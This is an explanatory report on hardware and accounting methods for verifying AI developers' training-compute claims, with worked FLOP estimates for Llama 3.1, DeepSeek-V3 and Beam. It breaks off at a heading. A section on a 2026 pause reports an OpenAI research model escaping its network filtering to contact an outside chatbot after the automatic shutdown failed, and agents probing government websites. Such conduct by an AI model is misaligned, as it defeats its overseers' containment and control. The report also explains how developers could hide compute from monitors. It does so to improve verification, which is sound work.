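# Hardware mechanisms for verifying AI training claims, and the research access to compute they depend on

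## Training runs, chips and the idea of a checkable claim

AI companies make claims about how they trained their models, such as how much computing power and which chips they used, and what data the models learned from. They sometimes also claim that they did no other training at the same time. Hardware verification is the attempt to make such claims checkable by examining the machines that did the training, so that nobody has to rely on the company's word. This interests regulators, rival companies, and governments that might one day sign an agreement on AI. Most of the methods are still proposals or prototypes.

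### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Most developers keep the details to themselves, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the making of six models almost from end to end. The largest has about 375 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes. The team used Nvidia's H200, an AI chip (a processor built for AI work, most often a GPU) with 141 gigabytes of memory. The model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would also take far too long to train it.

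Developers put the chips in servers and join the servers with fast networks. Each of the K2 Team's servers held eight H200s, each with its own network connection carrying 400 gigabits a second. The links inside a server are faster still, and the team kept the heaviest traffic there, where eight chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes network software that Meta, a bigger developer, built for clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

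Training goes in steps. At each step, the largest K2-Horizon model received a batch of 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 33.5 million tokens. Each group of chips took a share of the batch, ran the model to predict every next token, and calculated how to adjust each weight to make those predictions slightly better. The chips then pooled these corrections over the network, updated the weights and started on the next batch. The team repeated this 450,000 times, for 15.1 trillion tokens, before shorter stages that focused on longer documents and particular skills.

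Because the chips have to stay synchronized, a fault in one server can stop the whole job. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and resume from the last good one. Saving can also fail, so the system that *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes on the Aurora supercomputer keeps two checkpoints. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them to free storage, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. Anyone checking the run afterwards can use only the checkpoints the team kept.

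Real runs are also messier than this. Now and then the model's error jumped, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and tried again. During the main stage of training, it went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, and the deepest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps. In one bad stretch, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times. The abandoned branches used chips and electricity, but the final model contains nothing from them. Even an honest developer will therefore always have some compute that can't be accounted for by its finished model, so a dishonest one could try to pass off a secret run as a string of failures.

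Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers quote. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An Nvidia H100, the model before the H200, can perform at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

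### Prover and verifier

Two terms from cryptography describe the parties to a check. The prover makes a claim about its training and must support it, and the verifier checks the claim without taking the prover's word. The prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator, or two states that distrust each other might each play both roles.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that the prover described its declared uses of compute accurately and that it had no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of AI chips for several months. Hardware would provide only some of the evidence, with the rest coming from whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

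They also want the check to keep the prover's model, data and code confidential, which makes verification harder. Without that condition, a prover could hand over its training transcript, the full record of a run's code, data, settings and checkpoints. A company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to give that to a regulator whose computers might leak it, let alone to a rival government.

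Even a public training transcript leaves some claims unverified. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs, but a sceptic would still have to trust the team that those runs produced these files and that there were no other runs.

### Why the finished model is poor evidence

A verifier cannot rely on the finished model alone. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count them, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on, which chips the developer used, or how many earlier attempts failed.

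Outsiders do not even have the weights of a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user who queries such a model cannot confirm which model sent the answer, and judging from the output alone is unreliable. Anthropic is working on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but these would not show how the model was trained.

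Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores when developers had disclosed too little information. This method is reasonable for filling gaps in a database but far too imprecise for catching a developer that lies about its compute. For example, two of the K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, but one uses only about a seventh as many weights per token, so its training needed roughly a seventh of the arithmetic. It scored just 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests. A compute estimate based on those scores could be wrong by a factor of several, even though the developer wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

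### Why look at the chips

Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which are easy to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual argument that compute has three properties these files lack. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and quantifiable, because operations can be counted.

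Some of this checking can already be done from a distance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, drawing 170 megawatts. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and what it knows of chip supply. Public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends supplementing them with satellite images as independent evidence. The largest sites are much bigger than Horinger, which has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

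On present evidence, a verifier cannot learn very much by counting a developer's chips from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The uncertainty in the count is therefore large enough to hide dozens of such runs. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were used for. OpenAI, for example, split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development.

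Chips can be hidden. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats large-scale smuggling as an established problem for American export controls. Still, slipping chips past customs is easier than concealing the power supply and cooling of a site where tens of thousands of them run for months. The case for looking at chips therefore depends on there being large numbers of them, and it weakens as the training run gets smaller.

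### The 2020 report

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that now builds verification equipment, traces the field to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Brundage and colleagues published this report in April 2020, a month before the language model GPT-3 appeared, and it grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. They complained that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. They wanted verifiable claims instead, meaning statements that could turn out false and that evidence can show to be more or less likely. They did not ask for mathematical certainty. Four of their ten recommendations concerned institutions, three software and three hardware.

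In one of their hardware recommendations, Brundage and colleagues asked industry and universities to develop security features for AI chips or, failing that, to agree on good practice with existing secure hardware. One such feature is a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. iPhones store face-recognition data in one. In 2020 enclaves existed only on ordinary processors, while AI work was moving to specialised chips, and each new chip design would need new and expensive security work. Brundage and colleagues saw promise in combining these security features with attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. They also acknowledged that researchers had already found ways to break some enclaves.

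Developers had no standard way to measure and report the computing power a project used, even if they wanted to report honestly. Multiplying 8-bit numbers demands much less of the hardware than multiplying 64-bit numbers, yet each multiplication counts as one operation. A project may also use several kinds of chip, or build on a model that somebody else trained. The report recommended that one or more AI labs measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. Its most useful idea on this subject, mentioned only briefly, is that an auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so discover unreported work. Compute accounting turns this idea into a procedure by measuring the compute available to a prover and checking that declared work explains nearly all of it.

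The remaining recommendation was that government funding bodies should substantially increase the computing power available to academic researchers. Brundage and colleagues included it because the distribution of computing power affects who can check a claim. If a company states how much compute it used to train a model, the direct test is to train the model again, and a department with a handful of servers cannot do that.

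They gave other uses for the same machines, including testing copies of models too large for a single computer and running automated tests that themselves need a lot of compute. They looked to governments because company support for academics rises and falls with the company's fortunes, and because they wanted checkers with no financial interest in the answer. They did not claim that a checker needs as many chips as the developer, since running a model takes far less compute than training it. They left open whether the money had a better use. They mostly had processor time in mind, but research on verification equipment has since come to need servers that outsiders may open, fit with instruments and attack.

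### What has changed since

AI chips now routinely include some versions of the security features because they are useful for ordinary cybersecurity, Baker and colleagues report. Governments have also based rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above a threshold. Independent checking of such figures has advanced little since 2020, however. Ansari points out that these rules rely on figures the developers supply themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

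Demand for tools to verify AI training claims has grown faster than the tools themselves. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, and that the labs wanted a way to verify that everyone was slowing down together.

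Few people are building such tools. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers", and a specialist meeting in May 2026 drew just over 100 people, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* by the research organisation FAR.AI. Amodo is assembling a pilot on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines re-running parts of the declared work with network taps, which are devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers as a testbed. A government-funded red team, whose job is to try to defeat the system, controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures.

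Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a prototype monitor that detects forbidden training from the electric current a GPU draws. Kimpson measured the current over 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model to the pattern of permitted work, in this case idling and answering queries. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson alternated forbidden training with permitted work to disguise it, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the statistical model depends on a recording of permitted work, and the operator supplies that work. If the operator trains an AI model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training entirely.

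## Stating the claim and the standard of proof

Kimpson's monitor could raise an alarm only because Kimpson had first defined which work was permitted and which was forbidden. Public statements about AI training are rarely that definite. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. That may well be true, but no measurement could refute it, because if a model did turn out to lie in its reasoning, OpenAI could reply that it had claimed only to minimise the chance.

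A version of the claim that evidence could refute is "no training run for this model gave or withheld reward because of the text of its chain of thought". One line of training code that scores that text would disprove it.

### Writing a claim that can fail

A claim about compute needs more parts. Suppose a developer states that between 1 March and 31 May it trained one model, at one named site, on at most 3,000 H100s, with less than 10²⁵ FLOP including failed attempts. It also gives a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. Without the hash, the developer could show the verifier a smaller model than the one it built. Without the dates, it could say that a run it wanted to leave out happened in another period. Without a rule on whether failed attempts count, such as the branches the K2 Team abandoned, the developer and the verifier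 could get different totals from the same logs.

The number of chips also affects how hard the claim is to check. At 40% of peak speed, 3,000 H100s can perform about 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so counting the chips is nearly enough to check the claim. If the site had 30,000 chips, the count would help very little, and the verifier would need to know what all of them were doing.

If measurement error means the true figure can be up to 30% higher than the measured one, a reading of 9×10²⁴ FLOP doesn't show whether the run stayed under 10²⁵. The verifier can confirm compliance only for readings below about 7.7×10²⁴. The parties should agree beforehand whether readings between 7.7×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ count as compliant, because neither will want to concede the point once a reading is in dispute.

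Other types of claim need the same treatment:

| Type of claim | A form that evidence could refute | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of compute | Training model M took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, failed runs included | Chip logs or power records that put the total over the limit by more than the agreed error |
| Data and method | M learned only from the listed files, using the listed code | A repeat of one stretch of the training that ends, beyond normal variation, at different weights; long passages in M's output that occur in no listed file |
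| Place and cluster | The run used only the 3,000 chips at site B | A signed record of the run from a chip elsewhere; too few working chips at B to do the declared work in the time |
| Inference only | The chips at site B answered users' queries and trained nothing | Weights that changed during the period; heavy traffic between servers that the queries do not explain |
| Negative | The company trained nothing larger than M this year | A larger model, or the checkpoints and logs of a larger run |

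"Inference only" is hard to define precisely. Inference means running a finished model, but reinforcement learning, a kind of training, also involves generating many answers. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it according to its score. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the company's system for tracking and stopping its models, lists sampling for model training among its "research inference" workloads. A chip doing that work performs the arithmetic of inference, so the claim has to cover where the answers go afterwards.

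Negative claims, such as "we trained nothing larger", are hard to verify for a different reason. A single larger model refutes the claim, but a verifier that finds none learns little unless it knows where else to look. Unexplained chip-hours don't refute the claim, but they should stop anyone from accepting it. An agreement can therefore put the burden of proof on the prover, for instance by treating unexplained chip-hours above a stated share of the total as a breach.

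### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts:

1. The declared models and their outputs came about in the way the prover describes.
2. The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could do forbidden work.

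One of their examples shows why all four are necessary. Suppose a rule requires developers, before widely releasing a leading model, to test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The result is worthless if the developer submitted a different model from the one it releases. Even an honest test of the right model gives little assurance if the same building also produced a second, untested model. A verifier can also account for every chip in that building and still know nothing about a building the developer never declared.

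The claim "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP" is mostly about how the prover made one model. Checking the claim "we trained nothing larger" takes much more work, because it also requires an accounting of known sites and a search for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues propose gathering evidence through three technical layers (security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power) and three that depend on people. They think any one layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so several together would give redundancy. But they expect the technical layers to be open to circumvention until much more research is done, and they call the effectiveness of the human layers unclear. They also treat whether the rule is a good one as a separate question. A verifier could prove that a training run stayed below some limit without anyone knowing whether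 models below that limit are safe.

### What the law asks for

Existing law requires far less. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which, according to the Act's recitals, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same number. The words "integer or" are useful because chips can also do some of this arithmetic on whole numbers, and a rule that mentioned only floating-point operations would leave room to dispute whether those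 operations count.

A company may train a model that exceeds any of these thresholds, as long as it accepts the duties that follow. By under-reporting, it would avoid those duties.

Legal thresholds can also change. The EU may revise its figure, though Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute is already 50 times the EU threshold. A developer's claim should give a compute figure, because "below the legal threshold" may mean something else in two years.

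Britain's voluntary scheme also lacks the independent checks that Ansari found missing from the EU and American rules. None of the three had a technical means of detecting undisclosed training runs, or developers that stayed under a threshold by splitting training across reporting boundaries or by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The two state laws also rely on what developers publish and report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models that these newer laws cover, depends on the legal compute thresholds, so OpenAI itself first determines which of its models exceed them.

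The revoked American order included a threshold for cluster capacity, which would have been easier to check than a training total. The order applied to cloud companies hosting clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. An inspector can check capacity by counting chips on a visit, but has to reconstruct a training total from records because the training has already happened.

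### How good the evidence has to be

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on who might be cheating. A careless firm may forget its failed runs or make an arithmetic mistake. Its own records are decent evidence, and a verifier can compare them with the logs of chip-hours, chip types and power draw that cloud companies already keep for billing and other business purposes. A dishonest firm will edit its records, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the firm's control. But the firm still has to buy its chips from someone else, and its staff can resign and talk. A hostile state may be able to interfere with the chip supplier and silence the staff, and it can build a copy of the verification equipment and practise attacking it in private.

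Evidence that is adequate against one of these opponents can be useless against another. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, so a verifier can use the 95% figure when dealing with a careless firm but can infer very little from it about a dishonest one.

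Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and argues that the equipment should be tamper-evident but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. In International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, for example, a seal on a container doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but a broken seal shows that someone did.

That is enough only if the cheat minds being found out. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call such a party a covert adversary: it will break the rules if it expects to get away with it. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost to the cheat of being caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay when

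*p* × *C* > *G*

If a secret run is worth $1 billion to a firm and the verifier has a 5% chance of finding it, the penalty, including lost business, must exceed $20 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, the penalty must exceed $2 billion. These figures assume that the firm keeps its gain even if caught. If discovery eliminates the gain, the condition becomes *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, and the penalty at 50% need only exceed $1 billion.

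A verifier needs only one check to catch a covert violation. If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. This calculation doesn't hold if the checks aren't independent, for example if one bribed technician could defeat all three.

The verifier can raise *p*, but it has little influence over the other two quantities. Modest checks may deter a firm from avoiding the EU's reporting duties, because *G* is fairly small. Under a treaty that halted large training runs, *G* might be a lead over a rival power. A state that expected to be decisively ahead before anyone could respond might not mind exposure. Verification wouldn't deter that state, though it might give other states some warning.

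### Telling a fault from a violation

For deterrence, *p* has to be the chance that others will accept that cheating took place, which is lower than the chance that an instrument registers something odd. A hash mismatch looks the same whether the prover swapped the model, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software has a bug. Cheats will claim a malfunction if that excuse is always accepted, but the agreement will collapse under false accusations if it never is.

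False alarms could be very common. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is far too little data to estimate a rate, but if that rate held for every chip, 10,000 monitors would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A real violation would be hard to pick out among them.

Better instruments would help, but much of the remedy is procedural. The parties can first run the equipment on honest work to learn how and how often it goes wrong, then agree on an allowance for faults. If faults exceed the allowance, the prover must disclose more, in steps fixed in advance, until the parties can tell whether the cause was error or cheating. The allowance must also restrain the verifier, because a verifier able to provoke faults could otherwise obtain extra disclosures whenever it liked.

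The prover might refuse to continue. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can support a presumption of violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The verifier would then only have to show that the prover owed an explanation and withheld it, which is much easier than proving that a secret training run took place.

### OpenAI's September pause

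On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An agreement to slow AI development would consist largely of promises like this one, so OpenAI's claim to have paused is a good test case for verification.

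Even the dates of the pause need clarifying. OpenAI gives 20 September as the start, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt on 25 September. Both could be right if the company stopped one run on the 20th and the others later. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after the date the company later gave for the end of the pause.

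The scope of the halt is also unclear. TechSpot describes a halt to training, to evaluations and to running the most capable models with tools. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed. If "training" meant only reinforcement learning, then pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, could have continued throughout. An earlier two-week pause, announced in August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, applied only to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and smaller training runs continued.

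The condition for restarting was even vaguer. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. For the restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its containment.

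Condon and TechSpot both rely on OpenAI's statements that the pause happened, and neither mentions an outside check. Outsiders did detect other conduct. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website. Such attempts can leave traces on other people's servers, but a training run inside OpenAI's own network might not.

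Eleven days is long enough to matter. About 26,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and that is under 3% of a fleet of a million, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind. To check the pause, an outsider would have needed:

- A list of the models and activities that the pause covered, with exact start and end times.
- Hashes of each model's last checkpoint before the pause and of the checkpoint from which training resumed. A match would show that the declared run had stood still, though a copy could have been training elsewhere. The model that reached the chatbot will not resume training at all, so for its replacement the verifier would have to establish when the new run began.
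- A count of the chips at every site that OpenAI owned or rented, and a record of what each group of chips was doing. Many would have been busy quite properly, serving users or doing permitted research, so a high electricity bill would prove nothing.
- Power or network readings from those chips, to compare with the declared work. Nobody can take these afterwards.
- Job logs that OpenAI could not have rewritten. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload, so complete records from it ought to reveal reinforcement learning. They might not reveal pretraining, which doesn't require the model to generate answers, and the company controls the system.

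OpenAI expects to have to pause again, according to Condon. Next time it could publish the list and the checkpoint hashes on the first day, at almost no cost and without revealing the weights. That would prevent the company from changing the claim later, though it would not prove that training had stopped.

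## Measuring the compute a training run used

A limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP is useful only if both parties would calculate roughly the same number for the same run. Developers estimate the total rather than counting each operation. They can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. A prover that falsifies one set of records has to make the other set agree with it, though the two methods are less independent than they first appear.

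### Counting from the model

For a standard language model, the training compute *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens the model reads during training. A token that the model reads twice counts twice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training data contained 13.7 trillion different tokens. The model read 23.8 trillion in all, because some of the data came round more than once, and the larger figure is the one to use.

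The 6 is the number of operations a chip performs per weight for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the weights, takes four more. A multiplication and an addition carry the error back to the previous layer, and another pair finds the correction for the weight. If the developer freezes some weights, the chip can skip that last pair for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore uses 4 for frozen weights. Applying the corrections adds almost nothing to the total, because it happens once per batch, and a batch can contain tens of millions of tokens.

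The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the passage. Nvidia counts 2.17×10¹⁶ FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens through Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 9% more than the formula gives. For Beam's main training stage, Reflection AI puts the omission at about 2%, since most of that model's layers compare each token with only the previous 512. The compute that full attention uses per token grows in proportion to the length of the passage, so the formula can greatly underestimate the compute for a stage that trains on very long documents.

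Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Beam has 256 such blocks in most layers and uses eight at a time, so only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights are active for any one token. For such models, *N* should be the number of active weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reports that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of which are active for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active weights give 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the weights would give 6.0×10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

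Because the file of weights doesn't record *D*, a developer that wants a low total only has to claim fewer tokens.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method avoids *D*:

*C* = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the chip under ideal conditions. For the H100, Nvidia gives 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the workload achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and some of their circuits do other work. During the training of DeepSeek-V3, up to 20 of each chip's processing units were moving data, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

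Invoices and job logs can support the claimed number of chips and training time, and a data sheet gives the chips' peak speed. Utilisation is harder to check because it usually comes from the developer. Most developers calculate it by multiplying the tokens each chip processes per second by 6*N* and dividing by the peak speed, which makes the hardware count partly circular. A prover that secretly trained on twice as many tokens as it declared could also halve its reported utilisation, and the hardware count would still match the total calculated from declared tokens. To catch this, the verifier has to know how fast the run should have gone. It could briefly run the same code on the same kind of chips, but the prover might have used a faster version in the real run. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

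Developers also use two definitions of utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the training calculation requires, while hardware utilisation counts everything the chip executes, including repeats. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore often discard some and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight, so the chip performs about 8*ND* operations for 6*ND* of training. Older formulas sometimes use the 8, including the one for Nvidia's Megatron training software that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes.

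Hardware utilisation can be much higher than model utilisation. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and a model utilisation of 46.2%. A verifier who calculated the run's compute using hardware utilisation would get a total 25% higher than one who used model utilisation, from the same chip-hours.

The choice of peak speed causes a similar problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports runs in which each H100 averaged 558 trillion operations per second. That is 56% of Nvidia's theoretical peak, or 70% of the chip's estimated practical peak. Both percentages are correct, but multiplying 70% by Nvidia's peak would overstate the compute by about a quarter. It is therefore safest to ask developers for the achieved speed in operations per second and which operations it includes.

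### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about this 2024 model to try both methods. It has 405 billion weights, all active, and it read 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405×10⁹ × 15.6×10¹² ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure as the training budget. On the hardware side, Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours in the model's documentation. At the full 16-bit peak, those hours would amount to 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. Meta's engineers measured between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second per chip in different configurations, a model utilisation of 38% to 43%. Taking 400 trillion as typical:

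30.84×10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 400×10¹² ≈ 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware count is about 17% higher. Attention could account for up to 9 percentage points of that. Recomputation accounts for little, since Meta avoided it for passages of about 8,000 tokens, which made up most of the training. Much of the rest is probably lost time. The measured speeds are for chips that were working normally, but the chip-hours probably include time Meta spent recovering from faults. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to GPU memory. The hours may also include later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens do not cover.

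A 17% difference is small for this field. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. With this much variation, a substantially false declaration could go unnoticed. If Meta had declared 12 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, its two totals would have differed by a factor of 1.5, which is close to that average.

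Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, and suggest using the geometric mean as the official figure. Averaging makes sense for honest errors but is less helpful against a dishonest developer, because a falsely low estimate brings the official figure below the true one. In that case, the gap between the estimates is more informative, if the developer has to explain it with logs.

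### DeepSeek-V3 and number precision

DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the H800 has slower links between chips and is slower on 64-bit numbers, but neither difference affects the 16-bit and 8-bit peak speeds used here. The main training stage took 2.664 million H800-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips would have done 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP from the model count implies a utilisation of 35%. At their 8-bit peak, they would have done 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 17%.

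Both percentages describe the same run. DeepSeek did much of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits and kept more sensitive steps at higher precision, so the true ceiling is somewhere between the chip's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. The choice of peak matters when a verifier uses chip-hours to set an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used. If the developer had secretly trained in 8 bits, a limit based on the 16-bit peak would be too low by up to half. The developer would give up little by doing this, since 8-bit training reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25% in DeepSeek's tests on smaller models. A cautious verifier should base the limit on the fastest number format in which the chip can usefully train.

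Even a generous upper limit can expose a large error. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's weights gives a mistaken figure of 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times what the chips could have done at their peak 8-bit speed.

### Beam, a run from 2026

Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days and published two figures that most developers leave out. The first is the share of that time spent on steps that contributed to the final model, which was 77%. The rest went on crashes, restarts, discarded work and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. The second is the average utilisation during those steps, which was 18% because the chips took a while to get back to full speed after each of 103 recoveries. Multiplying the number of chips, the training time and both percentages by a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second per chip gives 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP,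 within 9% of the model count.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active weights | 405 billion | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Tokens read | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Compute from the model (6*ND*) | 3.8×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Chip-hours at 16-bit peak | 1.1×10²⁶ | 9.5×10²⁴ | 2.6×10²⁵ |
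| Model count as a share of that peak | 35% | 35% | 13% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam used almost the same compute in this stage, but Beam's chips could have done nearly three times as much. A verifier who knew only the type of chip and the hours could not rule out that Beam's main stage had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, though it used a third of that. A developer could also hide compute by understating its utilisation. If it achieved 35% on Beam's cluster but declared 13%, it would have more than enough hidden capacity to train a second model of the same size.

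Even a physical count of chips can overstate how many a training run used. Each rack in Reflection AI's cluster holds 72 chips, but the company assigned 64 of them to the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran lower-priority work in the meantime. An inspector would count about 770 more chips than the 6,144 in the declared run, and would need the scheduling records to find out what the extra chips had been doing.

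### What belongs in the total

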